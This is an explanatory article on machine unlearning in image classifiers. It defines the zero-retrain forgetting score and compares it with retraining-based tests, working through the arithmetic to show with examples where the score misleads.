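# Zero-retrain forgetting and membership inference as tests of whether a model has forgotten data

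## What it means for a model to have forgotten data

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to a 2015 paper by Cao and Yang and gives privacy law as one motive. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask an organisation to erase their records, but erasing a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. The same problem arises when training data turn out to be wrong, biased or in breach of copyright. Retraining without the data solves the problem, but for a large model this can take weeks and cost millions of dollars. Researchers have therefore developed cheaper methods that alter the existing model, and whoever uses one needs evidence that it worked.

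Two scores often serve as that evidence. The zero-retrain forgetting (ZRF) score compares a model's outputs on the deleted data with those of an untrained network. Membership inference tests whether an attacker can tell that an example was in the training data. "Forgotten" has several meanings, and how useful either score is depends on which one is meant.

Suppose a company has trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard research collection with 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The owners of 1,000 photographs ask the company to delete them. Those 1,000 are the forget set, and the other 49,000 are the retain set. The original model is the network trained on all 50,000. A retrained model is a network of the same design trained from scratch on the retain set alone. An unlearning method changes the original model, and the result is the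 unlearned model.

Exact unlearning guarantees the result that retraining would have produced. The simplest exact method is full retraining. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes another that needs less computation, introduced in *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019). It splits the training data into separate parts, trains one network on each part, and combines their predictions. Deleting one photograph then requires retraining only the network whose part contained it. But if the company had split its data into ten parts, 1,000 scattered photographs would almost certainly include some from every part, so all ten networks would need retraining and the method would no longer save computation.

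Approximate unlearning lacks the guarantee. The company might continue training the original model on the retain set, or adjust the weights to increase errors on the forget set, and hope the result is close to a retrained model. Most unlearning methods for deep networks are approximate, so evidence of forgetting has to come from tests.

### The retraining criterion

The usual standard is that nobody should be able to distinguish the unlearned model from one retrained without the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term "machine unlearning" should apply only where this is the goal, and that training a model to refuse certain questions is different.

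The standard concerns distributions of models because training is random. The initial weights and the order of the training examples depend on a random seed, so retraining twice would give the company two different networks, and neither would be the correct one to match. Comparing weights directly is misleading for the same reason. As Bourtoule and colleagues point out, models trained on the same data can have different weights, and a model can end up with the same weights as another that was trained on different data. Reordering a network's internal units also changes its list of weights without changing its outputs.

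The criterion therefore compares what unlearning produces over many random runs with what retraining produces over many random runs. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, and Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, both state it in a form that resembles differential privacy, a formal standard for limiting what a computation reveals about any one person. For every set O of possible models,

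Pr[unlearned model in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in O] + δ,

and the same inequality must hold with the two models exchanged. When ε and δ are both zero the distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a property that 20% of retrained models have must appear in between about 18% and 22% of unlearned models. Strictly speaking, then, the criterion is a test of the company's procedure. A single model file cannot pass or fail it.

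Checking directly whether a model has forgotten data takes a lot of computation. A modern network has millions or billions of weights, and estimating a distribution over them is infeasible in practice. Even a check that looks only at outputs needs many retrained models. Triantafillou and colleagues ran a public competition in 2023 in which entrants had to remove people's face images from a network that estimates age, and the organisers used 512 retrained models to score the entries. The most careful version of their protocol retrains 1,024 models for each of 20 repeated estimates, or 20,480 models for one forget set. They also describe variants that reuse models to reduce computation, and most of these preserved the ranking of the methods. Still, they concede that an approximate method is pointless if evaluating it takes more computation than retraining. The result also covers only the forget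 sets in the test, while the next request will concern different photographs.

### Measuring how far apart two outputs are

Evaluators mostly rely on outputs instead. For each photograph, the classifier gives ten class probabilities that add up to one. In this literature, its confidence usually means the probability it gives to the correct class. Comparing two sets of class probabilities requires a measure of distance.

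Take a deleted photograph of a cat. Suppose a retrained model R assigns 0.8 to cat, 0.1 to dog and 0.1 to deer, while the unlearned model U assigns 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Both give zero to the other seven classes. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from R to U takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities for each class and averages these with R's probabilities as weights:

KL(R‖U) = 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.4) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.48.

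It is zero only when the two lists are identical. It has two awkward features. The order matters, since KL(U‖R) comes to 0.55, and the value becomes infinite if the second model gives zero to a class that the first considers possible. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both by measuring each list against their midpoint M, here 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2:

JS(R,U) = ½ KL(R‖M) + ½ KL(U‖M) ≈ ½ × 0.132 + ½ × 0.117 ≈ 0.12.

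The ZRF score uses JS, which with base-2 logarithms ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no overlap. Both models in the example choose "cat", so they would score the same on a count of correct answers.

The 0.12 does not prove that forgetting was incomplete, because a second retrained model with another random seed might also assign 0.4 to cat. The calculation compares one answer from each of two models, whereas the retraining criterion depends on how such answers vary across many runs. Georgiev and colleagues come closer to this criterion by using 100 unlearned and 100 retrained models. For each photograph, they record every model's margin (roughly, how far the correct class leads the others) and compute the KL divergence between the two collections of margins.

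### Four things "forgotten" can mean

If the company announces that its model has forgotten the 1,000 photographs, it may be making any of these claims:

- The model's outputs resemble those of a retrained model.
- Nobody can tell that the photographs were in the training data.
- The weights hold no trace of the photographs.
- Nobody can bring the lost knowledge back cheaply.

The claim about weights is the strongest of the first three, provided "no trace" means that the weights have the same distribution as after retraining. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) proves that the KL divergence between unlearning and retraining is at most as large for anything computed from the weights as it is for the weights themselves. Outputs and an attacker's guesses are both computed from the weights. So if the we distributions match, the output distributions match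 too, and an attacker does no better than chance at telling unlearning from retraining.

A model's outputs can closely match those of a retrained model even though its weights have not changed, as a method from Georgiev and colleagues shows on the company's own problem. They first train many networks on random subsets of the data and use them to estimate how much each training image raises or lowers the output on any photograph x. To "delete" a forget set, they run the original model on x and subtract the estimated effects of the deleted images. For illustration, if the original model's margin on a photograph is 6.0 and the deleted images account for 2.5 of it, the corrected margin is 3.5. They tested the method on CIFAR-10 with nine forget sets, including a random one of 1,000 images, and the corrected outputs came close to those of retrained models for almost all photographs. But the original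 weights are unchanged, so anyone who obtained the file could skip the subtraction and use the original model. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that privacy may require deleting the original model, and they also present a second method that does change the weights.

Whether that counts as forgetting depends on the definition. Mercuri and colleagues call a removal exact when the outputs on every input have the same distribution as after retraining, and a perfected version of the subtraction trick would qualify. Yoon and colleagues define exactness over the model's parameters, so even the perfected version would not qualify. A survey also titled *Machine Unlearning* (2023) calls the lesser standard "weak unlearning" and warns that it guarantees nothing about the internal parameters. That standard may be enough for a company that only answers queries over the internet, but it is clearly not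 enough for one that publishes its weights.

Sometimes outputs also match because the deleted data hardly affected them. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models to study the deletion of single examples by retraining. A membership inference test with a fixed limit on false alarms missed many of these deletions, although all of them were real. When retraining changes the outputs so little, a method that does nothing may pass a comparison of outputs.

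Undetectability does not require a useful model. A company could replace its classifier with one that gives the same answer to every photograph. An attacker could learn nothing about the 1,000 photographs from the replacement, but its outputs would be very different from a retrained model's.

Judging whether a model has forgotten data by how easily it relearns that data requires a comparison with a model that never trained on it. Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, recovered deleted classes from several unlearned models by updating only the final layer, using artificial inputs and none of the original photographs. They also cite work by Siddiqui and colleagues in which further training on the retain set alone reversed the unlearning of individual examples. But a network that has never trained on a class may also learn it quickly, because features it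 learned from other classes carry over. Even a model retrained without the class could therefore fail a test that requires relearning to be difficult. For this reason, Dehghani and colleagues run the same procedure on a retrained model and treat recovery beyond that level as stronger evidence that the unlearned model retained something.

### Why low accuracy on the forget set is a poor test

More mistakes on the 1,000 deleted photographs do not mean that the unlearned model has forgotten more. A retrained model was not trained on those photographs, but a good classifier gets most new photographs right. In *Challenging Forgets*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted a random 1% of CIFAR-10 and retrained, and the new model misclassified 5.85% of the deleted images. At that rate, the company's retrained model would still label about 940 of the 1,000 photographs correctly. Fan and colleagues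 then searched for the forget set whose influence is hardest to remove, and the retrained model made no mistakes on it. The original model would do about as well on those images, so accuracy could not distinguish complete removal from no removal.

A better version of the check is whether the unlearned model matches the retrained model's accuracy, but an average can hide errors on individual photographs. Georgiev and colleagues point out that each deleted photograph has its own target, which is the loss (the training penalty for a poor prediction) that a retrained model would have on it. That loss is well above the original value for some photographs, but may barely change for those with similar photographs in the retain set. A method that raises the loss on every deleted photograph will overshoot the target for some and undershoot it for others, and these errors can cancel in the average.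 In the competition data of Triantafillou and colleagues, methods with a similar gap in accuracy from the retrained model received very different scores when they were compared with it photograph by photograph.

Overshooting can reveal which data was deleted. Golatkar and colleagues call this the "Streisand effect", after the singer whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. One method they tested trains the model on the deleted images with random labels. Afterwards, the model's probabilities on those images were spread almost evenly over the classes. A retrained model is also less confident on the deleted images than the original was, but its confidence varies from image to image. If an outsider tries a cat photograph on the company's classifier and gets a near-uniform answer, while other cat photographs get sensible ones, they have good reason to suspect that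 somebody asked for that photograph to be deleted.

### Deleting examples and deleting a class

All this assumes that the forget set is scattered over the ten classes. Many experiments instead delete an entire class, such as every cat. The retrained model has then seen no examples labelled "cat" and never gives that answer, so its accuracy on the forget set is zero. Golatkar and colleagues tested both kinds of deletion on CIFAR-10 with a small network, although the 100 images in their partial deletion all came from one class. The figures are error rates in per cent.

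| Model | Error on 100 deleted images | Test error | Error on a deleted class | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0 | 14.4 | 0.0 | 14.4 |
| Retrained | 19.3 | 14.6 | 100 | 21.1 |
| Final-layer entry for the class removed | 100 | 21.0 | 100 | 21.0 |

The last row shows a method called "hiding", which removes only the class's entry from the final layer. It works badly for the 100 images, failing on all of them, while the retrained model fails on about a fifth. For the whole class, its error rates almost exactly match the retrained model's, even though nearly all the weights are unchanged.

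Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, found the same with a larger network and current methods. After they applied random-label unlearning to only the final layer to delete one CIFAR-10 class, accuracy was 0% on that class and 93.39% on the others, compared with 0% and 94.74% for a retrained model. Zero accuracy is therefore the right target for a deleted class, but it is very easy to reach without removing much. A good result on class deletion is also weak evidence of how the same method would treat the company's 1,000 scattered photographs, where the right answer is different for each one. Real requests may fall between the two cases. Six of the nine CIFAR-10 forget sets that Georgiev and colleagues used are groups of similar images, such as dogs facing the same way, and they consider these more realistic than random sets.

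## How the ZRF score is defined and calculated

Approximate unlearning is supposed to avoid retraining, but any comparison with a retrained model requires it. In *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022) point out that nearly every existing measure had this problem. An evaluator can compute accuracy on the forget and retain sets without retraining, but Chundawat and colleagues do not think accuracy shows whether the information has left the weights. In their view, relearning time, membership inference and the distance between two models' outputs mean little without the same measurement on a retrained model.

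"Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?", a 2022 preprint published at the AAAI conference in 2023, introduced the zero-retrain forgetting (ZRF) score alongside a new unlearning method. The score was designed to need no retrained model, so that a model's owner could also use it after deployment. It reuses one component of the unlearning method, an untrained network.

### The unlearning method behind the score

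The method adapts knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another (the teacher). Chundawat and colleagues use two teachers. The competent teacher is the original model, and the incompetent teacher is an untrained network with random weights. The student starts as a copy of the original model. Training then keeps its outputs close to the competent teacher's on the retain set and moves them towards the incompetent teacher's on the forget set.

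Write S for the student's class probabilities on a photograph, C for the competent teacher's and T for the incompetent teacher's. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

L = (1 − l) × KL(C‖S) + l × KL(T‖S),

where l is 1 if the photograph belongs to the forget set and 0 if it belongs to the retain set. Only one of the two terms is therefore active for any photograph.

Suppose the original model gives a cat photograph 0.91 for "cat" and 0.01 for each of the other nine classes, while the incompetent teacher gives every class 0.1. If the photograph is in the retain set, the loss at the start is zero, because the student is still a copy of the competent teacher. If it is in the forget set, the loss with natural logarithms is

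KL(T‖S) = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.91) + 9 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01) ≈ −0.22 + 2.07 = 1.85.

At first, only the forget set changes the weights. Those changes soon alter the student's outputs on retained photographs too, and the first term corrects those outputs. The loss on a deleted photograph reaches zero only when the student's output equals the incompetent teacher's.

To avoid the Streisand effect, Chundawat and colleagues wanted the student to give random-looking answers on the forget set rather than consistently wrong ones. In their main image experiments, the student trains for one pass over the forget set and 30% of the retain set. They report that this is about 70 times faster than retraining. When they deleted one CIFAR-10 class from ResNet-18, a standard image network, the student still classified 4.22% of that class correctly, compared with 0% for a retrained model. They attribute the remaining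 accuracy to the incompetent teacher, which assigns each class a probability of about 10%.

The incompetent teacher can be very simple. In one test, researchers replaced it with a smaller untrained network, and then with a generator that gives every class the same probability plus a little random noise. After they deleted images of rockets, the student's accuracy on those images was 1% with the full-sized teacher, 15% with the smaller one and 5% with the generator, compared with 4% for the retrained model. The researchers called the effect of the simpler teachers negligible, although the smaller teacher's 15% is well above the retrained model's 4%.

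They also tried a teacher that had trained briefly on half of the retain set. The JS divergence between the student's outputs and the retrained model's fell from 0.04 to 0.02 for rockets but rose from 0.04 to 0.08 for mushrooms. Using an untrained network takes less compute than retraining a model without the deleted images, but it is an imperfect substitute because the retrained model has learned from the rest of the data.

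### The formula

To compute the score, an evaluator runs the tested model and the incompetent teacher on every photograph in the forget set. For each photograph, the evaluator takes the JS divergence between the two lists of class probabilities, then averages the results and subtracts the average from one. With P for the tested model's output, T for the incompetent teacher's and n for the number of photographs,

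ZRF = 1 − (1/n) × [JS(P₁,T₁) + JS(P₂,T₂) + … + JS(Pₙ,Tₙ)].

A high score means that the model's outputs on the forget set resemble those of an untrained network. The calculation takes very little compute and uses neither the correct labels nor the retain set. The company with 1,000 deletion requests would run two networks on 1,000 photographs, but it would need to still have those photographs.

The same untrained network can serve as both the training target and the reference for the score. When it does, the unlearning loss on a deleted photograph is zero exactly when the JS divergence is zero, so a student with zero loss on the whole forget set would score 1.

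### Working it through for ten classes

For simplicity, this example assumes that the untrained network gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, although such a network usually favours some classes slightly. If the tested model also gives each class 0.1, the JS divergence is zero and the score is 1.

Now suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 1 and everything else 0. The midpoint M between the two outputs is 0.55 for cat and 0.05 for each other class. With natural logarithms,

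KL(P‖M) = 1 × ln(1/0.55) ≈ 0.598,

KL(T‖M) = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.55) + 9 × 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) ≈ 0.453,

JS(P,T) ≈ ½ × (0.598 + 0.453) ≈ 0.526.

The score is therefore about 0.47. Switching to base-2 logarithms divides the JS divergence by ln 2, or 0.693, which raises it to 0.758 and lowers the score to 0.24. The table gives the score for this output and several others, including the retrained and unlearned models' outputs from the earlier comparison on a deleted cat photograph.

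| Tested model's output | ZRF, natural logarithms | ZRF, base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 for every class | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 for one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for three classes (unlearned) | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 for one class, the rest spread evenly | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for three classes (retrained) | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 1 for one class | 0.47 | 0.24 |

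With a uniform teacher, the score doesn't depend on which class the model favors, so a model that is certain a cat photograph shows a cat gets 0.47, and so does a model that is certain it shows a truck. The score measures how evenly the model spreads its probability across all the classes, so the top class's probability only partly determines it. The retrained output, with 0.8 on cat, scores lower than the output with 0.9 on one class because it gives seven classes zero probability.

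If the teacher's output is not uniform, the score also depends on which class the teacher gives the highest probability. Suppose its random weights give "truck" a probability of 0.28 and every other class 0.08. With natural logarithms, a model that gives "truck" a probability of 1 then scores 0.64, while one that gives "cat" a probability of 1 scores 0.45, even though the teacher's higher probability for "truck" has nothing to do with the photograph.

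### How low the score can go

Chundawat and colleagues state that the score lies between 0 and 1, and that it is close to 1 when the model behaves completely randomly and close to 0 when its behaviour shows a specific pattern. If the score is calculated with natural logarithms, however, it cannot fall below about 0.31.

The reason is that the midpoint is half of P plus half of T, so it is never smaller than half of either. For every class, P/M and T/M are therefore at most 2, and their logarithms are at most ln 2. Each KL divergence is a weighted average of such logarithms, so neither can exceed ln 2, and nor can the JS divergence, which is the average of the two. It follows that

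ZRF ≥ 1 − ln 2 ≈ 0.307.

With base-2 logarithms the limit is 1, and the range does extend down to 0.

Even these limits are out of reach in practice. The JS divergence attains its maximum only if the two outputs have no class in common, but an untrained network gives some probability to every class, including whichever one the tested model chooses. When the teacher is uniform over K classes, the lowest score belongs to a model that is certain of one class. With natural logarithms it equals

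1 − ln 2 + ½ × [(1 + 1/K) × ln(K + 1) − ln K].

| Number of classes | Lowest score, natural logarithms | Lowest score, base 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

A score of 0.78 is the worst possible result for a two-class model but well above the minimum for a ten-class model, so scores from tasks with different numbers of classes are not comparable. A score is also hard to interpret without its logarithm base. The paper's formulas use "log" without a base. According to the conference version, Chundawat and colleagues ran their experiments in PyTorch, a programming library whose standard logarithm is the natural one, so the scores probably use natural logarithms.

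### What score to aim for

In the paper that introduces the score, Chundawat and colleagues argue that a higher score is not necessarily better, even though it means the model is closer to an untrained one. Their example is a classifier with a class for aeroplanes, whose training images include Boeing aircraft among others. After the Boeing images are removed, the model should still classify most Boeings as aeroplanes, because it has learned from other aircraft what aeroplanes look like. If it labelled them animals or vegetables, it would only have learned to misclassify Boeings.

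"Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?" says that a model that almost always puts Boeings in some unrelated class would score 0 and that one that gives every class the same probability would score 1. It considers both undesirable. By the formula, the first model would score no lower than one that confidently and correctly answered "aeroplane". The paper argues that the right score is the one a model retrained without the forget set would get. That score depends on the model, the dataset and the forget set.

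That requires a retrained model, which the score was meant to make unnecessary. The paper instead uses the score on a test set as a stand-in. The model has never trained on the test images, so it is as if it had "unlearned perfectly" what was in them. The company could run its model on 1,000 new photographs and compare the result with the score on the 1,000 deleted ones. If the test photographs scored 0.56, an unlearned model that scored 0.57 on the forget set would be close to the target, and one that scored 0.85 would be far above it.

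The substitute is reasonable for the company's forget set, because its 1,000 photographs come from all ten classes and a retrained model should respond to them much as it does to any new photographs of the same kinds. It works less well when the forget set is a distinct group. If the company deleted every Boeing, new photographs of Boeings would be a poor guide, because the original model was trained on Boeings and a retrained model would not have been. New photographs of other aircraft would also be a poor guide, because a retrained model would have been trained on many aircraft like them. None of the paper's tables compares a test-set score with a retrained model's, so the paper gives no evidence of how large the error would be.

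Their experiments on images show how much the answer depends on the group. They merged the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broad classes with five sub-classes each, and deleted one sub-class at a time. A ResNet-18 retrained without any images of babies still put 82% of them in the class for people, much as expected from the Boeing example. One retrained without rockets put only 3% of them in the correct vehicle class, presumably because the other vehicles in that class look so different. The retrained models' ZRF scores were 0.87 for babies and 0.93 for rockets.

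Yet in the same paper, Chundawat and colleagues take a rise in the unlearned model's score on rockets from 0.87 to 0.99 as a sign of effective forgetting, although 0.99 overshoots the retrained model's 0.93. Later work has tended to interpret the score the same way. *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques* (2024) repeats the formula and treats values closer to 1 as signs of effective forgetting. *Multi-Class Unlearning for Image Classification via Weight Filtering* (2023), which uses a randomly initialised version of the tested model as the reference, presents the score as an estimate of the model's randomness. Whether a published ZRF of 0.99 indicates effective forgetting therefore depends on the retrained model's score, which papers often do not report alongside it.

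### How settings change the score

The clearest comparison with a retrained model uses a different kind of data, sensor readings from smartphones carried by 30 people. Chundawat and colleagues trained a network to recognise six activities from these readings, then retrained without one person's data.

The original model classified 100% of that person's readings correctly, and the model retrained without them still classified 99.13% correctly, because people perform these activities in similar ways. The ZRF score did distinguish the two models, at about 0.57 for the original and about 0.72 for the retrained one, which is a point in its favour. The retrained model almost always gave the same answers as the original, but with less confidence.

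The unlearned model's score depended on how long the researchers ran the method and how much of the retain set they gave it. All results below use the same learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights.

| Passes over the data | 10% of retain set | 30% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

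Most of these differences are too large to be measurement noise, since the original model's reported score, which should be the same in every run, varied only between 0.56 and 0.58.

The learning rate had an even larger effect. With two passes and 30% of the retain set, raising it in steps from 0.0001 to 0.1 increased the score from 0.59 to 0.72, then 0.93, then 0.96. But the model with the highest score was also much less accurate on the data it was supposed to keep, with retain-set accuracy down from 90.4% to 72%.

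Chundawat and colleagues present this as flexibility, because the owner or customer can choose how random the outputs should be. But an owner who knows which score an auditor expects can also adjust the settings until the model produces it. In this experiment, the researchers used the retrained model's score of 0.72 as the target and chose the matching setting, which was two passes with 30% of the retain set and a learning rate of 0.001. Someone without a retrained model would have to rely on the test-set estimate, and an error in it would lead them to a different setting.

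Matching the score did not give the closest match to the retrained model's outputs either. The researchers also measured the JS divergence between the unlearned and retrained models. At the chosen setting it was 0.03, which they describe as very similar. But it was 0.01 at two other settings, a single pass with 10% of the retain set (ZRF score 0.62) and the lowest learning rate (ZRF score 0.59). Both of those models still classified all of the deleted person's readings correctly, and the second had a ZRF score close to the original model's. These are small differences between rounded figures, so they hardly prove that the gentler settings were better. They do show that two models can be equally far from the incompetent teacher on average without giving the same outputs.

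### Checking the published numbers against the formula

The activity scores fit the formula well if the logarithms are natural. With six classes and a uniform teacher, the lowest possible score is 0.55, and the original model scores just above that, at 0.57. That score corresponds to an average probability of about 0.99 for the model's top answer, which is plausible for a network that classifies every one of these readings correctly. The retrained model's score of 0.72 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.88. With base-2 logarithms, the original model's average would be about 0.90, which is possible but low for a network this accurate.

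The image scores are harder to explain. The original ResNet-18 scored 0.87 on rockets and classified 82% of them correctly. With a uniform teacher, the score for a given top-class probability is highest when the model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other 19 classes. If the top-class probability varies between images but has the same average, the score can only be lower. A score of 0.87 therefore means that the model's top-class probability averaged at most 0.47 with natural logarithms, or 0.38 with base 2. If that average had matched the model's 82% accuracy, the score could not have exceeded 0.65 with natural logarithms, or 0.50 with base 2.

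The gap is wider for the Vision Transformer, a larger network in the same experiments. Its original version classified 93% of mushrooms correctly and also had a ZRF score of 0.93. If the score is calculated with natural logarithms, the probability the model gave its top class must have averaged no more than about 0.33.

A network with such low confidence can still be right most of the time, since a class needs only a higher probability than each of the others to be predicted, but this would be unusual. *LoTUS* (Spartalis, Semertzidis and colleagues, 2025) describes overconfidence on training data as a known tendency of deep networks, and its unlearning method works by reducing it. An uneven teacher doesn't obviously explain the scores either. A teacher that happened to favour the class containing rockets would raise the score on rockets, but the original ResNet-18 scored between 0.84 and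 0.88 on all five deleted sub-classes, which belong to five different classes.

One of the activity results is also difficult to reconcile with the others. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) notes in an appendix that the square root of the JS divergence is a true distance, so the distance between two points can't exceed the sum of their distances to a third. The same rule applies to the square root of an average JS divergence over a set of inputs. At the highest learning rate, the retrained model's score of 0.71 puts it √0.29 ≈ 0.54 from the incompetent teacher. The unlearned model's score of 0.96 puts it √0.04 = 0.20 from the teacher, and the reported divergence of 0.07 between the two models puts them √0.07 ≈ 0.26 apart. The last two distances add up to only 0.46, which is less than 0.54. That is impossible if all three figures use the same readings,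 teacher and logarithm, and rounding is too small to account for the difference.

The arithmetic does not show what caused either mismatch. Among the image scores, the original model's is lowest, the retrained model's is in the middle and the unlearned model's is highest. This order may still be informative if the researchers computed the scores the same way for every model. The absolute values are less useful. If someone applies the formula to a 20-class model and gets 0.65, comparing that with the published 0.87 does not show that their model remembers more.

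## What the ZRF score leaves out

Suppose the company calculates the score correctly, gets 0.99 for the 1,000 deleted photographs, and concludes that its model has forgotten them. That conclusion depends on four assumptions:

- A model that never trained on the photographs would respond to them much as an untrained network does.
- If it would not, new photographs show what score to expect instead.
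- An unlearning method can reach the right score only by removing what the model learned from the photographs.
- The model's outputs on the photographs reflect what its weights still hold.

None of them holds in general.

### An untrained network is a poor stand-in

A network retrained on the other 49,000 photographs can still recognize cats and trucks, so it classifies most of the deleted photographs confidently and correctly. *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques* compares retraining with several other methods for deleting a random 5% of CIFAR-10 from a ResNet-18. The accuracies below are percentages of the original model's accuracy.

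| Model | Retain-set accuracy | Forget-set accuracy | ZRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 0.7925 |
| Retrained | 100 | 99 | 0.7959 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 100 | 100 | 0.7925 |
| Incompetent teacher | 99 | 98 | 0.9613 |
| Random labels | 97 | 97 | 0.9708 |
| SCRUB | 83 | 104 | 0.9999 |

Retraining raised the ZRF score by 0.0034, and the incompetent-teacher method raised it about fifty times as much. With a Vision Transformer, retraining lowered the score from 0.8646 to 0.8502, perhaps because the original model had not finished training and the retrained one was slightly more accurate.

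Selective Synaptic Dampening, which weakens the weights that matter most for the forget set, left the ZRF score unchanged to four decimal places. It apparently did almost nothing, yet its score is the closest of the four unlearning methods to the retrained model's. So for scattered deletions like these, even an evaluator who knows the retrained model's score can't use ZRF to tell whether a method removed the data or did nothing.

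A model retrained without a whole class can still be confident about examples of that class, so an untrained network is not necessarily a good match for it. *Multi-Class Unlearning for Image Classification via Weight Filtering* gives ZRF scores, as percentages, for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. VGG-16, a standard image network, scored 48.0 on digits it had trained on. Networks retrained without one digit scored 48.7 on the missing digit, averaged over all ten digits.

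With natural logarithms and a uniform reference, the lowest possible score for ten classes is about 47. The retrained networks must therefore have assigned almost all the probability to one class for most images of a digit they were never trained on, presumably because they classified it as another digit. An evaluator who expected even probabilities for an untrained digit would conclude that these networks retained information about it.

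### New photographs can give the wrong target

As with the Boeings, a test-set score is a poor guide when the company deletes a whole class, and the right target varies widely. Retraining without a digit raised VGG-16's score by only 0.7 points, while retraining a small Vision Transformer without a CIFAR-10 class raised its score by 17.8 points, from 49.8 to 67.6. The company can't tell from new photographs of the class how large an increase to expect.

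Chundawat and colleagues also do not specify which model to run on the test set. If the company uses the unlearned model, general damage can look like success. For example, a model that gives every photograph a probability of 0.1 for each class scores 1 on both the deleted photographs and the new ones. Using the original model on the new photographs avoids this, since the damage would then show up as a gap between the two scores.

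Spartalis and colleagues instead describe the target as the original model's score against the same untrained network, but they don't say which data to use. This would be the same as the test-set target if the data were unseen photographs, but if they were the forget set, the original model would have the ideal score before any unlearning.

### The score rewards imitation of its own reference

The incompetent-teacher method and ZRF can use the same untrained network, so a high score may show only that the model learned to imitate that network. It doesn't establish that the model resembles a retrained one, and the evidence on that question is poor.

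Spartalis and colleagues compared nine unlearning methods by the average JS divergence between each unlearned model and a retrained one on the forget set. When they deleted 10% of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 from a Vision Transformer, the incompetent-teacher model was the furthest from the retrained model. It was also the furthest on MUFAC, a set of face images sorted by age group. With ResNet-18, it was the furthest on CIFAR-10 but the second closest on MUFAC.

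The published divergences are safe to use only for ranking. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the figure for the incompetent-teacher model is 0.00024. If that were the actual divergence, the model's class probabilities would differ from the retrained model's by at most about two percentage points on an average image. But it classified 71% of the deleted images correctly, compared with 91% for the retrained model, so the published figures probably include a scaling factor missing from the formula.

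Training a model to imitate a random network can also leave much of the learned structure in place. Dehghani and colleagues applied the method to individual classes until accuracy on them was 18% or lower, and usually zero. An earlier relearning technique then brought accuracy on the ten classes in their table back to between 70% and 98%, although a model that had never seen those classes might also learn them quickly. *RULER* (2026) tested a variant without the competent teacher. The variant passed the checks on outputs, but a test of inner layers showed that the deleted records were unusually far from the retained ones.

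### A model can score 1 and keep everything it learned

The company could also leave its model unchanged and put a filter in front of it. The filter stores a fingerprint of each of the 1,000 photographs. When someone submits one of those photographs, the filter returns 0.1 for every class, and it passes any other image to the original model. If the reference also assigns equal probability to every class, the ZRF score is exactly 1. If the reference is an untrained network, the filter can run that network and return its output, which also gives a score of exactly 1.

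An exact-match filter for deleted photographs leaves every weight in the model unchanged. It also doesn't change accuracy on the retain set or on new photographs, so measuring accuracy there wouldn't reveal it. Changing a few pixels of a deleted photograph would probably be enough to get past it, and anyone with the model file could run the model without the filter.

An auditor who could inspect the system would notice the filter. Any test that looks only at outputs on a known list of inputs has the same weakness as ZRF. Georgiev and colleagues' subtraction method came close to matching even retrained models without changing any weights. ZRF is especially easy to satisfy because the filter needs no information about how a retrained model would behave.

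The method in *Multi-Class Unlearning for Image Classification via Weight Filtering* comes close to this example. It freezes the original weights and learns a set of masks for each class, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that reduce the contribution of parts of the network. A user picks a class when running the model, and its masks make the model behave as if it had forgotten that class. This is a convenient way to switch classes off, and it helps researchers see which parts of the network serve which class. But the method deletes nothing, since the original weights stay in the file and setting every mask to 1 restores the original network. Even so, the masked VGG-16 scored 79.2 on MNIST, far above the retrained networks' 48.7.

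A model can get a high ZRF score while still classifying the deleted images correctly. SCRUB, which trains a model to move away from the original model's outputs on the forget set while keeping its performance elsewhere, scored 0.9999 in the table above, yet its accuracy on the deleted images was slightly higher than the original model's. Such a score is possible because a model that gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and each of the other nine about 0.099 will classify every image correctly and still score 0.9999 against a uniform reference.

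### How later papers misread the score

Chundawat and colleagues warned against treating a score of 1 as the goal, but their own results encourage it. They wrote in the caption to their main table of image results that the score "should increase" after unlearning. In all ten experiments in that table, their unlearned model scored higher than the retrained one.

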